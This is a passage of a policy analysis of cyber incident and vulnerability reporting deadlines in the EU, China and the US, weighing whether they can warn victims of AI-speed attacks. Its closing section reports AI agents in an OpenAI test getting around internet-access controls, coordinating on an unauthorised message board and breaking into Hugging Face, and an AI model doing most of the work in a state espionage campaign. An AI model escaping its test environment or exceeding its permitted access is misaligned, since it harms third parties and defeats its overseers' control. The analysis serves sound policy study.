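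The Commission published guidance in July 2026 on when a manufacturer becomes aware that attackers are exploiting a flaw. According to Jones Day (2026), this happens once an initial assessment has given the manufacturer "a reasonable degree of certainty". Addleshaw Goddard notes that the information can come from a customer complaint, a distributor or a news report. Article 14 sets no time limit for the assessment, so a company that takes three days to confirm a complaint has four days from receiving it to send its early warning.

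The rule works reasonably well in the invented case. If the software company learns of the attacks from CISA's catalog on day 18 and confirms them that day, its early warning is due on day 19. The intruder does not reach the insurer until day 21. If the company also warns its customers on day 19, the insurer has two days to disconnect its servers. The insurer may also learn from the company's licence records about the third server it had forgotten.

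The warning arrives in time only because the attacker is slow to move from one victim to the next. The table shows the share of exposed servers that attackers would reach at two invented speeds, counting from when the manufacturer becomes aware:

| Time since the manufacturer became aware | 5% of remaining servers a day | 50% of remaining servers a day |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours: early warning due | 5% | 50% |
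| 72 hours: fuller notification due | 14% | 88% |
| 96 hours: possible sharing with other countries, if the first team waits for a promised patch | 19% | 94% |

At the higher speed, attackers compromise half of the servers before the first report is due, not counting those they reached before the manufacturer knew. The Act's reports can therefore warn other users in time only if attackers move at human speed. Even when attackers are faster, the reports still give national teams an overview of exploited products and help authorities decide whether a manufacturer has broken the rules.

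The start event is also a problem when attackers are slow, because an intruder can stay hidden for weeks or, like the BRICKSTORM spies, for more than a year. Victims who discover an intruder still have to work out which flaw was used and tell the manufacturer. ENISA seldom knows how an attacker got in. Victims may know more, but manufacturers probably never hear about many attacks on their products.

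The Act offers a partial remedy when a manufacturer has not noticed the attacks itself. Anyone may report a vulnerability voluntarily, and if it is being exploited, the national team must inform the manufacturer without undue delay. This would start the manufacturer's 24 hours. Voluntary reports must go directly to a national team because the platform does not accept them yet.

### China's 48-hour rule

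Under Chinese rules that took effect on 1 September 2021, companies that make network products in China must report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it, even if no one has exploited it. They must also fix it promptly and notify any users who need to act.

| | EU | China |
|---|---|---|
| Start event | Manufacturer becomes aware of active exploitation | Manufacturer discovers or learns of the vulnerability |
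| First report | 24 hours | 2 days |
| Recipient | National response team and ENISA | Industry ministry |
| Unexploited flaws | Voluntary | Mandatory |

Although the Chinese deadline is twice as long, the report can arrive much earlier. In the invented case, a Chinese manufacturer's report would have been due two days after it heard from the researcher, which was 78 days before the patch. The EU report was due 19 days after the patch. A government that used the extra time to help fix the flaw or protect important systems could prevent even the first attack, which the EU rule cannot do.

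China also restricts how researchers share flaws. They generally may not publish a flaw before the manufacturer has a fix, or give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the manufacturer. In late 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months. An Alibaba engineer had found the flaw in Log4j, a logging tool used by software around the world, and the company had told the tool's American maintainers without promptly telling the ministry.

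The main foreign concern is that Chinese intelligence agencies can use the reports for attacks. In 2022, Microsoft suggested that the rule probably explained why Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days. That is plausible, but better detection could also have raised the number detected. In 2023, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced how the ministry's information could reach organisations linked to the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service. These sharing arrangements are stronger evidence than the rise in zero-days, though they show only that spies could get the reports in time to use them.

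### A store of unpatched flaws

The EU faced a similar objection while negotiating the Act. In an open letter in October 2023, dozens of security specialists warned that dozens of government agencies would have access to a live database of unpatched flaws. They feared that intruders would steal from it and that governments would use it for spying. They asked lawmakers to let manufacturers wait until a fix was available before reporting, forbid agencies from using the reports for intelligence or attacks, and exempt good-faith research. Lawmakers included the research exemption but kept the early reports, and Articles 14 to 17 do not explicitly ban agencies from using the reports for intelligence.

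cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure*, from an independent guide to the law, calls the resulting register a powerful defensive tool but also "an extraordinary target".

Governments have lost control of such secrets before. In April 2017 an unknown group published attack tools that the US National Security Agency had developed, including an exploit for a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but in May the WannaCry ransomware used the exploit to spread around the world and disrupted British hospitals. A working exploit is more dangerous than the short description in an EU report, but the case shows that even a spy agency may fail to protect such secrets.

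Sharing reports more widely also gives intruders more places to find them. If a product is sold throughout the EU, 28 organisations can receive the report: the 27 national teams and ENISA. If each had a 1% chance per year of an intruder getting in and reading its reports (an invented figure), independently of the others, the chance of at least one such breach in a year would be 1 − 0.99^28, or about 25%. With only the first national team and ENISA, it would be about 2%. This calculation leaves out the platform, which adds a single point of failure.

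Microsoft's experience suggests that companies take this risk seriously. Microsoft gives trusted security firms advance notice of flaws so that they can prepare defences. After the SharePoint attacks in July 2025, it investigated whether one of those firms had leaked information. It later stopped sending sample exploit code to firms in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, including China. The change shows how one country's reporting rule can reduce the information its own defenders receive from abroad, though it does not prove there was a leak.

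### The EU's safeguards

The first safeguard is that the EU collects far fewer unpatched flaws. At VulnCheck's ratio of 1.4 exploited vulnerabilities for every 100 published CVEs, a register of all vulnerabilities would be about 70 times as large as one of exploited vulnerabilities only. At least one attacker already knows about each exploited flaw, so a leak does less additional harm. It can still do a lot of harm if, for example, it gives ransomware gangs a flaw that a spy agency has been using against a few ministries.

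The second is that a national team may delay sharing a report. The conditions are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026). The danger of sharing must outweigh the benefit, and handling restrictions must not be enough to control it. In addition, at least one of these must apply:

- The manufacturer expects to provide a fix or other effective protection within 72 hours. If it doesn't, the team must share the report.
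- Somebody could build an exploit from the information in the report. The team may then wait until protection is available.
- The team can give the others enough information to protect their countries without sending the full report.
- The team is acting as an intermediary between a researcher and the manufacturer, who have not yet agreed to disclosure.

A team may also withhold reports from another country's team if it has good reason to doubt that the other team can keep them secret. If an intruder has compromised the platform, a team may stop using it.

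A team cannot use these grounds to withhold a report from ENISA. Only the manufacturer can start the process for withholding details, by stating in its 72-hour notification that a special ground applies. For example, it may state that attackers have used the flaw in only one EU country, or that sharing information about it would create an imminent high risk. ENISA then receives only general information about the product and the exploit. If it sees a risk to the whole EU market, it can recommend full sharing but cannot order it.

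ENISA must also protect the platform, and information about unpatched flaws may be shared only with people who need to know. National teams and manufacturers tested the platform before launch. The security company AISLE (2026) says it has reviewed the platform's code with AI and will keep doing so. AISLE is advertising its own work, but continuous review makes sense if attackers can use AI to look for flaws in the code.

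### Whether AI makes early reporting more dangerous

AI strengthens the case against collecting reports of unpatched flaws. Someone who stole a list of them used to need skilled people to turn each flaw into an attack. If a model can do that work overnight, the thief can use the whole list right away. This matters most for China, where the list includes flaws that attackers may not have found yet.

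It also makes short descriptions more dangerous. The Commission expects that a report will only rarely contain enough for an unskilled attacker to build an exploit without further research, for example when the vulnerable version differs only slightly from an earlier, safe one. But an AI agent with a copy of the file-transfer server might need little more than the fact that a malformed upload can run commands. If so, most reports could meet the condition for delay, and national teams could hold back many of them until a patch exists, even though unpatched flaws are the ones users most need to contain.

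But faster attackers also make secrecy more harmful. If attackers already have an exploit and can try it on every server overnight, keeping the flaw from defenders for three days mostly helps the attackers. Other attackers may use the same AI tools to find the flaw themselves.

When a flaw is being exploited, the best response is probably to send users a short instruction quickly and restrict the technical details to a few people. The insurer can disconnect its file-transfer servers without knowing what is wrong with the upload feature. Attackers can still learn from the instruction which product to examine, but not where the flaw is. The Commission's third ground for delay already allows national teams to share such partial information. A firm deadline for telling users would protect them more than shortening the 24-hour deadline for telling authorities.

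AI makes it harder to justify collecting reports of unexploited flaws centrally, because attackers gain more from stealing them and most of the flaws would otherwise never have been used. The EU will face a smaller version of this problem when ENISA opens the platform to voluntary reports, which can include unexploited flaws.

### The 90-day custom

Security researchers use coordinated disclosure to limit who knows about an unpatched flaw. In the invented case, this practice gave the software company 90 days to release a fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for zero-days, helped make 90 days the standard after adopting it in 2014. The deadline gives manufacturers time to write and test a patch, but also puts pressure on them, because some used to leave privately reported flaws unfixed for many months.

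At the rediscovery rate that Lbath and colleagues cite, the chance that somebody else finds a given flaw during the 90 days is about 1.4%. If AI made rediscovery ten times as frequent, the chance would be about 13%. For the 23,019 findings that VulnCheck says Anthropic claimed in May, the expected number of rediscovered flaws would rise from about 330 to about 3,100. The tenfold increase is an assumption, but people who run similar models on the same code may well find many of the same flaws.

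A shorter deadline would reduce this risk. If AI made rediscovery ten times as frequent, the chance of it happening within 30 days would be about 5%. But a manufacturer that receives hundreds of AI-discovered flaws at once may need more than 90 days to fix them, and publishing an unpatched flaw on day 30 would reveal it to attackers.

AI companies have so far tended to give manufacturers more time. In June 2025 OpenAI set no default deadline for disclosing flaws it finds in other companies' software, partly because it expected AI to find more flaws and more complex ones. Anthropic kept the 90-day disclosure period for flaws found by its Mythos model in 2026, but allowed up to 45 more days before publishing the technical details. Extra time after a patch gives users a chance to install it, though it protects them less if attackers can use AI to work out the flaw from the patch.

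In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which it announces the manufacturer, the product and the deadline, but no technical details, within about a week of reporting a flaw. It did this because fixes often take too long to reach users through other companies' products, not because of AI. The announcement could still help a fast attacker choose which product to search, so the trial's safety depends on the technical details being hard to guess.

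If attackers start using a flaw on day 40 of the 90 days, the manufacturer has to report it to the EU within 24 hours of learning of the attacks. A national team acting as the intermediary may still delay sharing the report until the researcher and the manufacturer agree. Project Zero normally gives manufacturers only seven days once it knows of attacks, so a researcher who follows its policy could publish the flaw before the other national teams hear about it.

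## US company reporting: public disclosure to investors and confidential reports to government

The EU and China collect manufacturers' reports of unpatched flaws in confidence, but a company listed on a US stock exchange must disclose a serious cyber incident to the public, including the attacker. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted this rule in July 2023. US banks must also report some incidents to their regulators in confidence. A 2022 law will extend confidential reporting to much of the country's critical infrastructure, but the government has not finished the detailed rule.

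### Four business days after finding an incident material

US companies use Form 8-K to announce important events between their regular reports. Item 1.05 of the form covers material cybersecurity incidents. An incident is material if it is substantially likely to matter to a reasonable shareholder's investment decisions. Once a company decides an incident is material, it has four business days to file the form. It must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and the actual or likely effect on the company. If it does not yet know some of this, it has to say so and file an amendment within four business days of finding out.

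A company could gain time by putting off the decision. The SEC first proposed that companies decide "as soon as reasonably practicable" after discovery, but some objected that this would rush companies, and the final rule says "without unreasonable delay". The SEC (2023) gives examples of unreasonable delay in its adopting release. A board committee may not postpone its meeting beyond the time it normally takes to convene, and a company may not rewrite its procedures to allow more time to assess incidents. A company that knows thieves have taken a large amount of especially important data cannot wait to decide until it has counted every file.

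Suppose the insurer that lost its claims files in 40 minutes is listed in New York. The theft ends at 1:40 a.m. on a Saturday, and an analyst finds the break-in at 9 a.m. Executives and lawyers spend the next few days estimating the damage and decide on Thursday that it is material. The form is due the following Wednesday, 11 days after the theft.

The SEC gave companies four business days to report cyber incidents because that was the deadline it had adopted for Form 8-K in 2004, not because of anything about cyber attacks. Companies have the same four days to announce that they have changed auditors or lost a chief executive. Commenters suggested five, 15 or 30 days for cyber incidents, but the SEC saw no reason to treat them differently from other events.

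### What delay costs investors

The SEC wanted faster disclosure because investors who do not know about an attack trade at the wrong price. It cites 2021 figures showing that companies took an average of 42 days to discover a breach and then a median of 56 days to disclose it. It also cites a study which found that, in the three days after companies announced attacks, their shares did 0.84% worse than those of comparable companies, an average loss of $495 million. Those two figures imply a typical company worth about $59 billion, so they may not apply well to small companies.

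The cost of delay is easy to estimate for an invented company. Suppose it is worth $10 billion, an attack reduces that by 0.84%, and investors trade 0.5% of its shares each day. Until the company discloses the attack, buyers overpay each day by about

$10 billion × 0.5% × 0.84% = $420,000

Over four trading days they overpay by about $1.7 million. Over 56 calendar days, or about 40 trading days, they overpay by $16.8 million.

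The attack's duration does not affect this calculation, so Item 1.05's main purpose does not depend on attacks moving at human speed. The argument that four business days is too long for investors would have been equally strong in 2004.

Attackers can also profit at investors' expense by betting against a company's shares before it announces the breach. The SEC worried that such profits would encourage more attacks. One commenter replied that a fixed deadline could make the announcement date easier to predict, and so make the bet safer. The SEC conceded that this would reduce the rule's benefits if attackers could do it, but said it was unclear whether they could.

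### Announcing an attack before it is over

A company may have to file while an intruder is still in its network or while the flaw the intruder used is still unfixed. Commenters on the SEC's proposal warned that a public announcement could tip off the intruder and attract other attackers to the same flaw. If the flaw is in a supplier's product, attackers could also exploit it at other companies that use the product.

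The SEC accepted some risk of tipping off intruders in order to inform investors, but limited that risk by requiring less information than it had proposed. The final rule dropped proposed requirements to state whether the incident was continuing, whether anyone had taken data and whether the company had fixed the problem. A company may also omit technical details about its response, systems or vulnerabilities if disclosing them would impede its response or repairs.

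This permission protects the company that files, but not necessarily others. If the insurer has already disconnected its file-transfer servers, naming the product would not impede its own response, but it would show attackers what to look for elsewhere. The insurer does not have to name the product unless the product's identity is a material aspect of the incident, but a cautious lawyer who fears a shareholder lawsuit may prefer to disclose too much.

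Faster attackers make a premature announcement more dangerous. Someone who read a filing in 2023 had to find the company's exposed systems, guess which one had the flaw and then obtain an exploit, which could take days or weeks. An AI agent might do much of this on the evening of the filing. Suppose the company needs three more days to close the flaw. If the filing creates a 1% daily chance of another attack, the chance of at least one more attack over the three days is about 3%, compared with about 88% if the daily chance is 50%. Both daily figures are invented. The SEC said in 2023 that it could not quantify the risk.

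The SEC noted in the release that AI could help people who cannot program to write attack code. It also cited research that found no link between more specific disclosures and later attacks. But those studies covered companies' general descriptions of their cyber risks, which are much less useful to an attacker than news of an unfixed flaw.

The danger that a public filing will help attackers is reduced because companies rarely have to file at once. The SEC expected that few would have to disclose an incident within a week of discovering it. If a flaw is still open after a week, fast attackers may well find it without the filing. Many fast attacks will also be over by then, leaving no intruder to alert.

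Tipping off the intruder matters most when the intruder is a patient spy. Staff may need weeks to find every hidden way the spy could get back in, and they want to close them all at once. If the spy reads about the investigation before then, automated tools could help him destroy evidence or hide elsewhere before staff can react. Item 1.05 therefore depends on attackers moving at human speed in one fairly unusual situation, when a company has decided that an incident is material but has not yet contained it.

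Some commenters asked the SEC to let companies delay disclosure until they had contained the incident. The SEC refused because it thought the final rule no longer required details that attackers could exploit. The delay would also have been longest for companies that were slowest to remove intruders, and their investors probably have the most to worry about.

### The Attorney General's power to delay

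A company can postpone disclosure if the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety and tells the SEC so in writing. The delay can last up to 30 days and be extended by up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add a final period of up to 60 days on national security grounds, for a total of up to 120. The SEC can grant more time after that.

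In the best-known case, AT&T learned in April 2024 that hackers claimed to have copied its customers' call and text records. The records covered nearly all of its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved delays in May and June, and AT&T disclosed the theft on 12 July. There seems to be no official public count of companies that have requested or received a delay.

The power does not help with an ordinary ransomware attack on a chain of shops, even if the staff are a day away from removing the intruder. Five banking and securities associations also object to the process in SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026). The victim has to contact the FBI or another agency with detailed information promptly after determining that the incident is material. Officials then have to decide on preliminary facts within the same four business days. The associations add that this is especially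 hard for small companies and that a government shutdown could leave too few officials to handle requests. These are good reasons to simplify the process, especially if attackers can exploit an announcement within hours.

### How often companies have used Item 1.05

Companies have rarely used Item 1.05. Debevoise, a law firm that tracks the filings, counted 29 companies that had reported incidents under it between December 2023, when the rule took effect, and 21 May 2026, according to compliancehub.wiki's *SEC Cybersecurity 8-K Disclosure Two-Year Tracker 2026*. Fifty companies, including five of those 29, had reported incidents under Item 8.01, an optional heading for other events. *Cybersecurity Disclosures*, a page from the data vendor edgar.tools, gives a much higher count for Item 1.05, with 71 incidents at 48 companies by mid-June 2026.

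The two counts must use different methods, or one omits some filings. Debevoise's list had reached 26 companies by February 2025, according to *Cyber Disclosure* (2025), so it grew by only three in the next 15 months. Even on the higher count, fewer than 1% of the roughly 7,300 US companies that file these forms have used Item 1.05.

Part of the reason, as Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025) recounts, is that in May 2024 the SEC's staff discouraged companies from filing under Item 1.05 for incidents that they did not consider material, which some had been doing. Companies then moved to Item 8.01. This made Item 1.05 more informative, because an investor who sees a filing there can now assume that the company thinks the incident is serious.

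The low count may mean that few incidents are material, or that companies are slow or reluctant to call them material. Investors cannot tell which from the filings, because companies must describe an incident's timing but do not specifically have to give the dates on which they discovered it and judged it material. With those dates, investors could see how long a company took to decide. By May 2026, the SEC had not brought a case specifically over a late or inadequate Item 1.05 filing, according to compliancehub.wiki.

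### The extortion group that reported its victim

In November 2023 the ransomware group ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, announced that it had complained to the SEC about one of its victims, MeridianLink, a California company that sells software to lenders. The group accused MeridianLink of failing to disclose the break-in within four business days.

The complaint had no legal basis. Companies did not have to comply with the rule until the following month. The four-day deadline also starts only when the company decides that an incident is material, and an outsider can't observe that decision. MeridianLink said it had acted immediately to contain the threat and had found no evidence of access to its main production systems.

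A threat to report a company for not disclosing an attack can frighten it into paying, even if a lawyer would dismiss the threat. The bank associations say that criminals have used Item 1.05 for extortion, and a group that automates its attacks could also automate its complaints. But the threat works only against a company that has not disclosed, so a victim can end this form of pressure by filing.

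### The campaign for repeal

The bank associations petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to repeal Item 1.05 and the matching requirement for foreign companies, according to Free Writings & Perspectives' *SIFMA and Other Industry Groups Petition SEC for Rescission of Cybersecurity Disclosure* (2025). In their April 2026 letter, they repeated the request and also asked the SEC to repeal Item 106, which requires companies to describe each year how they manage cyber risk.

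SIFMA and the other associations argue that public disclosure during an attack takes staff away from the response and alerts attackers before the government can warn other firms. Early statements are often incomplete, and shareholders' lawyers or insurers may use them against the company later. They call an announcement during an attack a "gift" to other attackers, but their letter does not describe a case in which a filing led to a further attack. That is a notable gap after more than two years of filings, although a victim might not know how a second attacker chose it.

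The associations also point out that filings under Item 1.05 more than halved in 2025, and that companies have made about 50 under Item 8.01 since the SEC staff's statement of May 2024. They take this as a sign that companies would keep disclosing without the rule. This is weak evidence, because the SEC's staff had told companies to switch to Item 8.01. compliancehub.wiki also notes that an early filing under Item 8.01 protects a company from the accusation that it hid a material incident, and repealing Item 1.05 would weaken that reason to file early. Item 8.01 has no deadline, and before the rule, companies typically took eight weeks to disclose a breach.

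The SEC's own Investor Advisory Committee backed the incident disclosure requirement when the SEC proposed it. The Cybersecurity Coalition, a security industry group, took a position in between. It supported disclosure about how companies manage cyber risk but worried about announcing incidents before companies had contained them, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Landmark SEC Rule Requires Cybersecurity Risk and Incident Disclosures*. The evidence supports this concern better than it supports full repeal, because the concern applies only to the period when an announcement can help an attacker.

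If the SEC keeps the rules, the associations want it to narrow the definition of an incident to match banking regulators' definition, which requires actual harm and a material disruption of the bank's business. The insurer might then not have to disclose the 40-minute theft of its files, because copying files may not disrupt its business. Investors would still want to know, since lawsuits and lost customers could cost far more than a day's outage.

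Political conditions favour repeal. DLA Piper's *The Future of the SEC's Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules* (2025) describes the rules' future as uncertain since Paul Atkins became SEC chair in April 2025 and Republican appointees gained a majority. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind its climate disclosure rules, which had never taken effect, according to Cooley's *SEC Proposes to Rescind 2024 Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026). In November it proposed to overhaul the disclosure of executives' pay, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026). It does not appear to have proposed anything similar for Item 1.05, which remains in force in December 2026.

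### Confidential reports from banks and critical infrastructure

Two other US rules require confidential reports: the banking regulators' 36-hour rule and the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), under which organisations will report to CISA.

| | SEC Item 1.05 | Bank rule | CIRCIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start event | Company decides the incident is material | Bank determines that a reportable incident has occurred | Organisation reasonably believes a covered incident has occurred |
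| Deadline | 4 business days | 36 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient | The public | The bank's main federal regulator | CISA |
| Ransom payments | No separate report | No separate report | 24 hours after payment |
| In force | Yes | Yes | Not until the final rule takes effect |

Banks have had to follow the 36-hour rule since May 2022. It covers incidents that have materially disrupted, or are reasonably likely to materially disrupt, a bank's services or important business lines, and incidents that could threaten US financial stability. Regulators require only a simple notice by email, telephone or similar means. Companies that provide services to banks must tell their bank customers as soon as possible about a disruption that has lasted, or is likely to last, four hours or more.

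The rule is meant to alert regulators to problems that could spread through the financial system. If a bank cannot make payments on Friday, other banks may be short of money the same day, however quickly the attacker caused the failure. But a thief who copies a bank's customer files without interrupting its services may not trigger the rule, although under separate guidance from 2005, banks should notify their regulator of such breaches as soon as possible. Under the EU's DORA, by contrast, a malicious break-in to a critical service counts as major if it may result in data losses.

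CIRCIA will cover far more organisations. Its reporting duties apply to operators in 16 sectors, including energy, health care and finance, and CISA estimated in 2024 that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 of them. Congress set the 72-hour deadline in the statute and barred CISA from requiring reports sooner. CISA has shortened patch deadlines for federal agencies, but it cannot shorten this reporting deadline if attackers get faster.

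The 24-hour limit for reporting a ransom payment starts with the payment, which may come days or weeks after the break-in. Such reports can help investigators trace the money. In 2021 the FBI recovered most of the bitcoin that Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company, had paid to a ransomware group about a month earlier. For recovering a payment, the speed of the break-in matters much less than how quickly the criminals can move the money out of reach.

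### The unfinished CIRCIA rule

CISA published its proposed rule in April 2024 but missed the October 2025 statutory deadline for the final rule. It delayed its target to May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026* (2025), and then to September. Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) attributes part of the later delay to a funding lapse that postponed meetings with industry. CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and it was still under review on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

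The final CIRCIA rule has been delayed partly because of questions about its scope. Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) explains that the statute sets the core duties, but the final rule could materially change their scope and how they work. Many commenters wanted a narrower rule that fits better with other reporting requirements. The bank associations count at least ten federal requirements for confidential incident reports from financial institutions. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the new rule to the existing ones, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

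For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Many companies outside banking can therefore suffer a serious attack without having to send any federal agency a prompt confidential report, unless another sector's rules apply. Disclosure to investors under the SEC's rule is a poor substitute for reporting to CISA, but the rule covers some of these companies, which is a reason not to repeal it before CIRCIA reporting is working.

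### Whether confidential reports can warn others in time

CISA wants to use the reports to warn other potential victims. Mascellino's report on the agency's new incident form quotes Chris Butera as saying that "one organization's detection is another's protection". The form, released in November 2026, asks victims to describe the attacker's actions using terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack techniques. This should make it easier to recognise when separate incidents belong to one campaign.

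At the slower of the two attack speeds invented for the EU's product reports, attackers reach 5% of the remaining targets each day. They will have reached a further 7% when a 36-hour report is due and 14% when a 72-hour report is due, so CISA could still warn most of the others. At the faster speed, 50% a day, the shares are 65% and 88%. These figures assume that CISA or the banking regulator sends a warning as soon as it receives a report.

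Before a report can warn other firms, somebody has to read it, check it, remove the victim's name and send out a usable version. CIRCIA tells CISA to review reports of continuing threats immediately for information it can share, but sets no deadline for issuing a warning. The agency has also been short of people. In September 2026 it was about to fill hundreds of critical vacancies (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). New staff would help, but a three-day deadline followed by a day of analysis is too slow against software that tries every exposed server overnight. CIRCIA's 72-hour deadline can produce timely warnings only if attackers work at human speed. The reports will still help with slower campaigns and with understanding how attackers work.

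We can also use the insurer's case to test the claim that Item 1.05 alerts attackers before the government can warn others. If CIRCIA were in force and covered the insurer, its report to CISA would be due at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, 72 hours after the analyst found the break-in. Its public filing would be due eight days later, on the Wednesday of the following week. Even if the insurer had judged the theft to be material on the Saturday it was found, the filing would not have been due until Thursday. CISA would still have had two days to send a warning first, which is short for a complicated investigation but long enough to share a malicious file's fingerprint.

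A victim can warn others before either deadline. The SEC says in its release that a company may alert similar companies and the government immediately after discovering an incident, and that doing so does not in itself mean the company has judged the incident to be material. The insurer could have called CISA and other insurers on Saturday morning, three days before the CIRCIA deadline, without starting the SEC's four-business-day disclosure period.

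## Two AI-run intrusions set against the deadlines

The 40-minute theft from the insurer is invented, so its timing is not evidence about real attacks, but companies have published accounts of two real intrusions in which AI did most of the work. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude model to spy on companies and governments. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment, which OpenAI had not intended, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

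### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the main account of the first case. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and investigated it for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them, notifying affected organisations and working with authorities. It published its report in November, about two months after detection. The attackers had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

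People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example from the report, Claude took one to four hours to go from scanning a target to exploring its internal network, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes. Together, these two stages would take three to ten hours of Claude's time and at most half an hour of a person's. Real attacks could take longer, because Claude sometimes had to wait for approval and sometimes reported stolen passwords that did not work. Some operations continued over several days.

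Anthropic did not publish the date the campaign began, the dates of the break-ins or the dates it notified each victim. It also did not say whether any victim had already noticed the break-in. The bans stopped the group from using those accounts but may not have ended the intrusions, because Anthropic found signs that the group had handed its access to other teams.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

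The second case has a much more precise timeline, mostly from the technical report OpenAI published in August 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit vulnerabilities. The agents got around the controls on their internet access on 8 July and guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They first obtained internal Hugging Face data at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July (all times are UTC) and first ran their own commands on its systems at 16:07. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator access to several clusters (groups of servers managed together).

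According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), Hugging Face's timeline puts the decisive step at 22:43 on Saturday, less than seven hours after the first commands. The agents copied source code early on Monday, and their last recorded action came at 14:14 that day, after the security team had cut their network access.

Accounts of the attack's length differ because they start at different points. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's count of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, which includes preparations on other companies' systems from 9 July. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the state's figure of roughly two and a half days, which fits the 58 hours between the first theft of data and the last action.

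According to the state, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for the research groups METR and Redwood Research, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. The attacking agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's users. They accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test.

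| | Espionage campaign | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Unknown | 11 July, 04:38 |
| Spread | About 30 targets and a handful of break-ins, on unknown dates | Administrator access within 13 hours of the first commands |
| Victim's detection | Unknown | By 13 July, hour unknown |
| Developer's detection | Mid-September 2025 | 19 July, 12:03; linked to Hugging Face on 20 July |
| Containment | Anthropic banned accounts over ten days; end of the intrusions unknown | 13 July at Hugging Face; from 19 July at OpenAI |
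| Developer's notice to victims | Within the ten days, exact dates unknown | Hugging Face on 20 July; other services later |
| Notice to authorities | Within the ten days, exact dates unknown | Hugging Face told law enforcement by 16 July; date of any report by OpenAI unknown |
| Publication | November 2025 | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July |

### A thought experiment with four deadlines

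The table shows when deadlines of six hours, 24 hours, 72 hours and four business days would have expired for Hugging Face and OpenAI, counting from five possible starting points. It applies every deadline to both companies, regardless of what the law required of them. The last column assumes that the company judged the incident material on the same day.

| Start event | 6 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours | 4 business days |
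|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI opens an earlier security incident, Sun 5 July 19:50 | Mon 01:50 | Mon 19:50 | Wed 19:50 | Thu 9 July |
| Agents obtain Hugging Face data, Sat 11 July 04:38 | Sat 10:38 | Sun 04:38 | Tue 04:38 | Thu 16 July |
| Agents run commands, Sat 11 July 16:07 | Sat 22:07 | Sun 16:07 | Tue 16:07 | Thu 16 July |
| Agents' last action, Mon 13 July 14:14 | Mon 20:14 | Tue 14:14 | Thu 14:14 | Fri 17 July |
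| OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert, Sun 19 July 12:03 | Sun 18:03 | Mon 12:03 | Wed 12:03 | Thu 23 July |

Most reporting rules would have required Hugging Face, as the victim, to report, and would have counted the deadline from when it noticed the break-in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, says only that it noticed "earlier this week". The agents' last action was at 14:14 on Monday. A six-hour deadline would have expired before then only if the company had noticed by 08:14 that day, and a 24-hour deadline only if it had noticed by 14:14 on Sunday. A deadline of 72 hours or four business days could not have expired in time, because the company would have had to notice by Friday afternoon at the latest, before the agents had taken anything.

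The delay in noticing mattered more than the length of the deadline. According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody gave them enough priority or combined them. If somebody had recognised the attack when the first commands ran on Saturday afternoon, a six-hour deadline would have expired 36 minutes before the agents' decisive step that evening, and a 24-hour deadline would have expired 22 hours before the attack ended. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

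A report alone would not have stopped the agents, and Hugging Face could do more by disconnecting them. OpenAI would have been the most useful recipient because it could have stopped the test. OpenAI says Hugging Face's investigation found the name of one of OpenAI's servers, but it doesn't say when. If that name had reached OpenAI's security team over the weekend, the team might have stopped the attack at its source.

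OpenAI did not recognise its part in the attack until a week after the agents' last action at Hugging Face, so any deadline starting from that discovery would have been too late to help Hugging Face. Even on OpenAI's own systems, a report within six hours would have done little to limit the damage. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 on 19 July, less than six hours after the alert at 12:03, and by then the agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys.

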